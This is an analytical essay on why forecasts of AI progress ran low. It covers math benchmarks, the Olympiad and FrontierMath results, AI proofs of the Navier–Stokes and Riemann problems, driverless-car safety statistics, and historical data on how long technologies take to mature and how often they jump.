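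*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reviews later forecasts, including Todd's own for FrontierMath, a harder test. It also reports a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Forecasters hired by Steinhardt's group | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
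| 2021 | The same forecasters | 52% on MATH by June 2025 | Over 90% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| 2022 | AI experts | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold standard in July 2025 |
| 2024 | AI researchers, median | AI solves a major unsolved problem around 2054 | First strong claim in September 2026 |
| 2025 | Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
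| 2025 | Todd | 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

These forecasts all erred in the same direction, and they came from different groups over four years. That is better evidence than a single miss like Fermi's ten per cent, which proves little. But the forecasts are not fully independent, since the same burst of progress after 2024 made most of them wrong.

### School contests and the Olympiad

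Every problem in MATH ends in a number or a short expression, so a computer can mark the answers. When the test came out, a doctoral student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. (The blog post *AI's bewildering rate of change* gives the starting score for AI as around 5%, which was roughly what GPT-3 managed. A smaller model with extra training in mathematics had reached 6.9%.)

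Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to pass 50% within four years. He thought at the time that this was bold, and he was not sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Google's Minerva, a language model further trained on scientific papers and web pages, passed 50% after one year.

Olympiad contestants must write full proofs for six problems over two days, with each problem worth seven points. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI reaching gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Even Yudkowsky, who made the argument from surprise, thought it unlikely, although his estimate was closer than almost anyone else's.

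Two DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in English, within the contestants' time limits. Both scored 35, the threshold for gold, which about a tenth of the human contestants reached. The Olympiad's graders marked the DeepMind model's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's.

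### FrontierMath and its corrections

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it, with answers that a program could check but nobody could easily guess. The best models solved less than 2%. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 research-level problems, on which the best score was about 5%.

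In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The new Tier 4 had 43 problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on Tier 4 and then solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The corrections make early and late scores hard to compare, because a model got no credit for a correct answer when the answer key was wrong. But they explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the 50 original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could score on any of those, 29 problems would have remained, and an overall score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of them.

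### How the models improved

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, so it can do very little computation if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps lets it use each result in the next step. Google's Minerva worked this way in 2022. It solved about 34% of the problems in the MATH benchmark in a single attempt, and 50% when Google ran it dozens of times on each problem and took the most common answer.

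From about 2024, laboratories also trained models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one, so nobody has to mark the steps. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. In one common version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and each attempt's weight is its score minus the average score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so training requires problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

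Laboratories also use more computation on each problem, through longer reasoning or more attempts. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 16 attempts give a 15% chance of at least one success and 64 attempts give 47%. In practice the gains shrink sooner, because some problems are beyond a given model however often it tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath. Going from one run to two raised the share of problems solved by 5.4 percentage points, and each further doubling added less, which suggested a ceiling below 50%. All the models of the time had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that they would stay below 70% however many times they were run. The later scores above 90% came from better models.

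Programs called formal proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician can write out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from axioms and earlier steps. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. An AI model can try thousands of arguments and keep only those that pass, and laboratories can use the results to train models.

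Lean is more than a decade old, but people rarely used it for long proofs because writing them was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI models now do most of that work.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers" when explaining the prizes. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

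The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system and presents it in both a written paper and a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the number of AI agents involved at 10,000.

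Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have had a combined running time of about 100 years.

Like the Wrights' two years, the 88 hours depend on where the clock starts. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on related equations for almost a year with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it started its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had fallen. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI's approach resembled theirs and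 asked whether its model had seen the drafts they kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before its release. Even by OpenAI's account, the rumours gave the company a reason to think success was possible, which earlier mathematicians didn't have.

The claim is also narrower than some headlines implied. OpenAI's proof involves an outside force pushing the fluid, and it leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one. Clay's rules allow such a force, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* explains that the result covers two of the four statements that would settle the prize question. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

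### What specialists have verified since

According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. The institute awards a prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it.

In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the two do not match. In Lemma 8.6, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves, so the Lean check does not guarantee that the paper, which is the version people can read, is correct. The result probably still holds. Hansen told Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that he thinks the code does contain a solution,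 just not the one in the paper, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs. In early December Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli report that draws on the BBC, still described researchers as less confident in this proof than in the later one for the Riemann hypothesis.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Given that warning, Todd's claim that AI had by then solved hundreds of important open problems is too strong. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October complained that AI labs were flooding the field with papers that people could barely follow.

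Three days before that meeting, on 26 October, OpenAI had announced solutions to three more problems. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use for most of the fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires two proofs, that the theory rests on sound mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the first. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that OpenAI had still not shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee members said they did not fully understand.

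The most thorough check so far is of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. The communities' library of mathematics already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly the one in the library. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that mathematicians have formally proved sound, assuming ordinary set theory.

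On the same day as the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Nobody could fully check it at first, because a key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released.

Whether the median forecast of 2054 has already failed depends on what counts as AI solving a problem. The Riemann proof is the most secure, but a mathematician chose the approach. OpenAI's agents seem to have done more of the Navier–Stokes work themselves, though the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and models worked together. The Yang–Mills result settles only half of its problem. A strict judge might wait until a proof has been in print for the two years Clay requires, but the median forecast would still be more than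 two decades too late.

### Why the forecasts were too low

One of the two mistakes Todd says he made in his forecasts was not fully grasping that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%. In percentage points the first rise looks tiny, so progress is easy to miss when scores are low, as it was when only 1% of the human genome had been sequenced.

His rule can't hold for scores above 50%, since they cannot double. A common remedy is to use the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. The odds are about 0.02 at a score of 2%, 0.67 at 40%, and nearly 16 at 94%. The table shows different ways of extending the trend in FrontierMath scores, from 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, by nine months.

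| What stays constant | Projected score, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 64% |
| Growth rate of the score | 274% |
| Growth rate of the odds | 86% |
| Actual score | 94% |

The odds come closest, and even they fall short. (The exercise uses only two points, and Epoch corrected the problems in between, so it illustrates the scales but does not test them.)

Todd's other mistake was to average two trends. AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a result halfway between the two trends, and the faster one continued. A halfway forecast is defensible for someone who must give a single number. But if one trend leads to 20% and the other to 60%, a narrow range around 40% will miss both, so a forecast range should be wide enough to include them. Todd's range for FrontierMath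 was too narrow, and the actual result was above it.

Forecasters can also overshoot when they correct for these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who expected scores on a coding test to climb quickly to the top predicted 88% for 2025, but the result was 81%.

Neither mistake explains the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 very well. The MATH benchmark was new, so Steinhardt's forecasters had almost no trend to plot on any scale. Those who made forecasts about the Olympiad in 2022 could not have known how well reinforcement learning on checkable answers would work for language models. Like Szilard before the discovery of fission, they had no measurement to follow.

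Solutions to unsolved problems were also hard to forecast, because no score measured how close AI was to solving one. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He expected a gap between hard problems whose answers someone already knows and problems that demand a new idea, but the gap turned out to be small. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the result. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Some of the thousands of public predictions about AI will come true by luck, so Schmidt's success is weaker evidence than the errors of a whole panel.

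### Is mathematics a special case?

Test problems can leak into training data, and a model that has read a solution may repeat it. This is a serious worry for MATH, because many of its problems and solutions were on the web. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had paid for the original set and had access to most of it. This became public only when the company announced a high score in December 2024. Leaked answers can't explain the later results, because the 2025 Olympiad problems were new the week models attempted them, and nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

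Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A program can mark millions of attempts, which provides the signal for reinforcement learning, and Lean can catch a false step in an argument that no person could read. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable. A new drug still needs years of trials. The 2025 Olympiad proofs are a partial counterexample, because they were written in ordinary English and marked by people, and OpenAI said it had used general methods meant for work that is hard to verify. Most fields still lack a fast and reliable way to check work, and forecasts that extend the pace of mathematics to all cognitive work assume that models can do without one.

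Many mathematicians object that solving problems is only part of their work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a joint letter in which they called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). In every famous case of 2026, people had posed the problem long before, and OpenAI gave its agents a list of such problems. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, and he admits that he can't yet explain the parts it worked out.

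James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% sure the proof was correct, but said he and his colleagues had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

This objection matters because the definition of AGI covers nearly all cognitive work. A mathematician's job includes choosing fruitful questions and explaining answers, and no test with a record of forecasts measures either. But a system that could only solve problems set by people would already replace a great deal of expert work. Developers have also so far aimed AI at famous questions, so we can't conclude that it is unable to pose good ones itself.

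Some of the solved problems may have been closer to solution than their reputations suggested. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem needed more labour, which AI can supply in bulk. He knows of no such groundwork for the other half of the problem, and he guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution is far off. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his guess as they scored the 2022 forecasts.

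## Driverless cars and the gap between demonstration and reliable use

In October 2005, five vehicles drove themselves across 132 miles of desert in Nevada. Companies later promised the public driverless cars, with target dates between 2017 and 2021. At the end of 2021, Americans could hail a driverless car only in part of the Phoenix area.

Driverless cars had to be reliable in a way that the AI systems in biology and mathematics did not. Biologists can test a doubtful part of an AlphaFold prediction, and Lean can reject a false proof, but nobody can check a car's decision at a junction before the car acts on it.

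### From the desert to paying passengers

In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody inside. The vehicle that went farthest, also from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over 7 miles. When DARPA repeated the race 19 months later, a car from Stanford University won in just under seven hours, and four others finished. Between the two races, the best distance doubled about every four and a half months on average.

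The 2007 race took place on the streets of a disused air force base, with other moving cars but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the eleven starters finished.

Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, dates Waymo's driverless public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles.

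By then most of the industry's promised dates had passed.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: available to ordinary people within five years | Public service in part of one city after eight years |
| Nissan, 2013: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | None by 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: taxis with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
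| Tesla, 2016: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not done by then |
| General Motors (GM), 2017: a large city taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, was more careful. He told an audience in 2016 that press estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that both were partly right because driverless cars would arrive in easy places long before difficult ones.

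Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Driverless cars are supposed to pull over when something goes wrong, but here doing so made her injuries worse. Cruise did not properly tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits three weeks after the crash. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

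### The arithmetic of rare failures

A car that drove 99.9% of its miles without causing a crash would crash every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, gives a 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or about one every 91 million miles.

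Engineers find the common failures quickly because they happen often. The rest come from many different situations, each of them rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is too often to ignore. But *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that Google's test cars drove only about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. In that distance they would have met only about 120 of the 1,000 kinds, most of them just once, which gives engineers very little to train or test on.

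Every tenfold cut in the failure rate also means driving ten times as far to see the next failure. Simulation helps, since engineers can replay a rare event thousands of times with variations, but they first have to know or guess that it can happen.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far cars would have to drive to prove that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car's death rate is below *F*, its developer needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

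n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

The formula assumes that nobody dies. With the same confidence level and the 2025 death rate, the required distance rises with each death:

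| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 5 | 956 million |

Showing that a driverless car is slightly safer than a human driver takes much longer than showing that it is far safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20% lower death rate. It also objects that RAND and two companies with similar estimates used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

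The human death rate used to judge driverless cars also changes. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a developer would need 303 million miles without a death as evidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the table's first row. But people have died in crashes that involved them. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car driven by a person ran into an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco. Waymo's statistics count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. (The national death rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.)

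### Waymo in late 2026

By September 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Three of those cities, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, opened to the public that month (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in total. About 357,000 rides a week were in California, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

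Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, so the total doubled about every five months on average until June 2026. Growth had slowed by the end of that period, when the 50 million miles added in the last quarter imply a doubling time of about ten months. Waymo has put its current pace at over 4 million miles a week, roughly one of every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. If use keeps growing, its current level is still far below 20% of its eventual peak.

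Two comparisons with human drivers, one by the company and one by IIHS, both favour Waymo.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| All crashes that people would normally report to the police | – | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | – |

Waymo takes the human crash figures from police records for the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The 95% figure means that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

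The raw records look worse, with Infobae citing 797 crashes in six months from federal reports, but these can include any physical contact. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

IIHS therefore had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

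Some critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human driver, who may be drunk or tired, or driving an old car without automatic braking. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) asks for a comparison with cars of the same age that have common driver-assistance features. An insurance study that Waymo cites makes part of that comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Trips without passengers also explain little of it, since crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on a passenger being hurt, were 82% less frequent for Waymo than for human drivers.

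Crash statistics can also miss failures that hurt nobody. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, thinks summary figures can serve as publicity and play down traffic jams and unusual cases. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. The software could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but so many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that the replies were slow. Unlike most mistakes by human drivers, this kind of failure affects a whole fleet at once.

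There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets they serve. The evidence does not cover snow or most freeway driving, and it is not yet enough to show whether the cars also cause fewer deaths per mile.

### Wrong promises, or early ones?

Some of the promises now look right except that their dates were too early. Ford promised driverless taxis for 2021, and Waymo was running them in 15 cities five years later. The service Brin promised in five years took eight to reach part of Phoenix and well over ten to reach most of the other cities. Tesla's promise of a million robotaxis is much further from being met. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 4,000, it would pass a million in 2034, fourteen years after Tesla's date.

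Nissan and Tesla promised cars that private owners could buy and let drive themselves, but these still don't exist. IIHS notes that no vehicle can yet drive without human input under all conditions. Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limit analysts have raised (Quartz, 2026), and staff can advise the cars remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software until 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving was nowhere near finished, and that companies had partly moved the driver out of sight rather than removed them.

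The record supports calling the promises "ten years early" for a taxi service in chosen cities, but nobody yet knows how early they were for a car that can go anywhere a person can. AGI is more like that car, so someone who forecasts AGI from a system that does well in selected jobs may repeat Nissan's mistake.

The forecasters of the 2010s also lacked a measure of reliability. Fermi's group could measure *k* in a small pile and knew what value they needed. After the desert races, engineers could measure how far a car drove, and that number rose very quickly. But they needed to know the number of miles between serious failures, and measuring that for deaths would have taken hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The early demonstrations were little help in estimating how much work was left.

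### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Its errors build up over a long task much as a car's do over a long drive. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent can't correct mistakes, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. This is one reason a model's time horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. One successful demonstration of a long task is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would finish it.

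The comparison doesn't hold for tasks where mistakes do little harm. A programmer can test an agent's code and throw it away if it fails. The agent can also make several attempts and keep one that passes, as models do with proofs in Lean. A car gets only one attempt at each junction. Agents can therefore become useful at failure rates that would keep any car off the road, and companies can learn from millions of failures without hurting anyone.

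Agents lose that advantage when they take irreversible actions, such as sending payments, deleting the only copy of a record or controlling machinery. Their developers then need very low failure rates, and lower rates take more work to measure.

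## How typical the fast cases are and what they share

Fission, solar power and AlphaFold are well known partly because they surprised people, so they can't show how often technologies move that fast. Estimating that requires a larger group of technologies that weren't chosen for their speed. Researchers have timed dozens of technologies from invention to wide use and searched long records of progress for sudden jumps.

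### How long technologies usually take

Gross and colleagues, who timed Germany's solar panels, also timed 12 other technologies, from cars to cash cards. They measure from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use reaches 20% of its peak, or 20% of the latest figure if use is still growing. For power stations, they use installed capacity instead of the number in use.

| Group | Technologies | Range (years) | Median (years) |
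|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer and end-use products that replaced an older one | 5 | 20 to 32 | 27 |
| Consumer and end-use products for a new market | 4 | 22 to 69 | 35.5 |
| Electricity generation | 4 | 39 to 55 | 43 |
| All | 13 | 20 to 69 | 32 |

The nine consumer and end-use products have a median of 27 years. LCD televisions were the fastest of the 13 technologies, at 20 years, and cars were the slowest, at 69. Nuclear power took 39 years and solar power 55, so both were slower than the median, although they are standard examples of surprising speed.

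The figure for cars shows a weakness of the method. Americans owned 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and first reached 20% of that number in 1954, but cars were already common in America by the 1920s. The 20% mark came so late because population and incomes kept growing for the rest of the century, which raised the peak.

Other features of the method make technologies look faster than they were. Gross and colleagues mostly studied each technology in a country that adopted it early, such as France for nuclear power. When a technology's use is still growing, it reaches the true 20% mark later than they calculate. For example, they count LED lights at 24 years, although they say LEDs had not really reached the mark. LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016.

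The largest bias comes from leaving out technologies that failed. The median of 32 years measures how long successes took, not how likely a new technology is to succeed. If the sample had included five more technologies that never reached the mark, the median would have been 42 years. With 13 such failures, it would have been more than 69 years.

Other samples give similar durations. *The Market Evolution and Sales Take-Off of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covers products launched in the United States over a period of 150 years. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) reports that those 30 products took an average of 30 years to get from invention to the market, and that sales took off 14 years after that. The arrival of new firms explained the timing of the take-off better than falling prices did.

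Bento and Wilson timed the early phase of 16 energy technologies. They counted from when a manufacturer first sold a product in series, rather than as a one-off, until 2.5% of potential buyers had adopted it. This phase lasted 22 years on average. It took 4 years for catalytic cracking (an oil refining process), 13 for nuclear power, and 85 for stationary steam engines. These numbers depend heavily on the definitions. With the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end, the average rises to 75 years.

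If technologies had been maturing faster over time, that would matter for AGI. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter early phases. Newer products in Gross and colleagues' sample appear to mature faster, but many of them hadn't reached their peak, which shortens their measured times.

### Sudden jumps

A technology that takes decades to mature can still advance in one large, surprising step. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for such steps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). The investigation covers 38 records of progress, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest message across the Atlantic.

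The researchers measure a jump by extending the earlier trend and calculating how many years early the new result came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year until then. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

When a trend is exponential, the same calculation uses doublings. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives rose from roughly half that of the same weight of TNT to twice that of TNT. That is two doublings, or 500 years for each. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is 2,250 times the previous best, or 11 more doublings. At the old rate those would have taken about 5,600 years. (These are round numbers, and AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years.)

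Grace suggests several reasons why this jump was so large. Fission tapped a new source of energy and received far more funding than earlier explosives. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort. A chain reaction also does very little below its threshold. But the jump was in explosive power per unit of weight, and the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

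AI Impacts found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress to at least one record. Besides nuclear weapons, they include the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, and an Egyptian pyramid. The others are less familiar, and not all were useful. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Some famous advances are not among the ten. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and computer chess improved smoothly.

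Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in other measures. Counting smaller and less certain jumps, the 16 features in the study averaged 4.6 each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. A jump may also signal faster progress to come. In 14 of the 15 records where the pace of progress changed sharply, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

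Twelve of the 38 records (32%) contained at least one large, clear jump. The researchers had chosen records that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology. He judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is 4 of the 50 technologies (8%).

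Sempere's count rests on one person's quick judgement, and he warns that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. The list also contains mostly technologies that succeeded. The less selective sample produced a rate only a quarter as high, which suggests how much the choice of cases can matter.

### The selection objection

Michael Aird argues in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the famous forecasting failures have the same problem more severely. Yudkowsky and Ord wanted to show that experts can be badly wrong about new technologies, and they had the whole history of technology to draw on, so they would have found good examples whether experts err often or rarely.

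Suppose experts have declared 1,000 technologies impossible or distant. They made 10 mistakes if they were right 99% of the time, and 990 if they were right 1% of the time. A writer could find four mistakes to cite in either case, so the four examples are almost no evidence of how reliable experts are. Four forecasts drawn at random would be much stronger evidence, because the chance that all four are wrong is 96% if experts are right 1% of the time and one in 100 million if they are right 99% of the time.

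Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same few cases. They probably influenced one another, but clear failures may also be hard to find. He treats the overlap as weak evidence, since he had not searched for more cases himself.

The main reply is that a few clear failures are enough to refute certainty. If someone claims that AGI must be far off because leading experts say so, a single case in which such experts were badly wrong shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, however rare such errors are. Aird agrees, and thinks this point may be all that Ord and Yudkowsky need to argue for working on AI safety now.

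One commenter argued that even hand-picked examples are informative if the set they come from is small. If there have been about 100 major technological advances, and flight and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% surprised almost everyone. Aird accepted this and noted that AGI would belong in the same set. A 2% chance of being caught unprepared may justify precautions against something as important as AGI, but it hardly justifies expecting AGI early.

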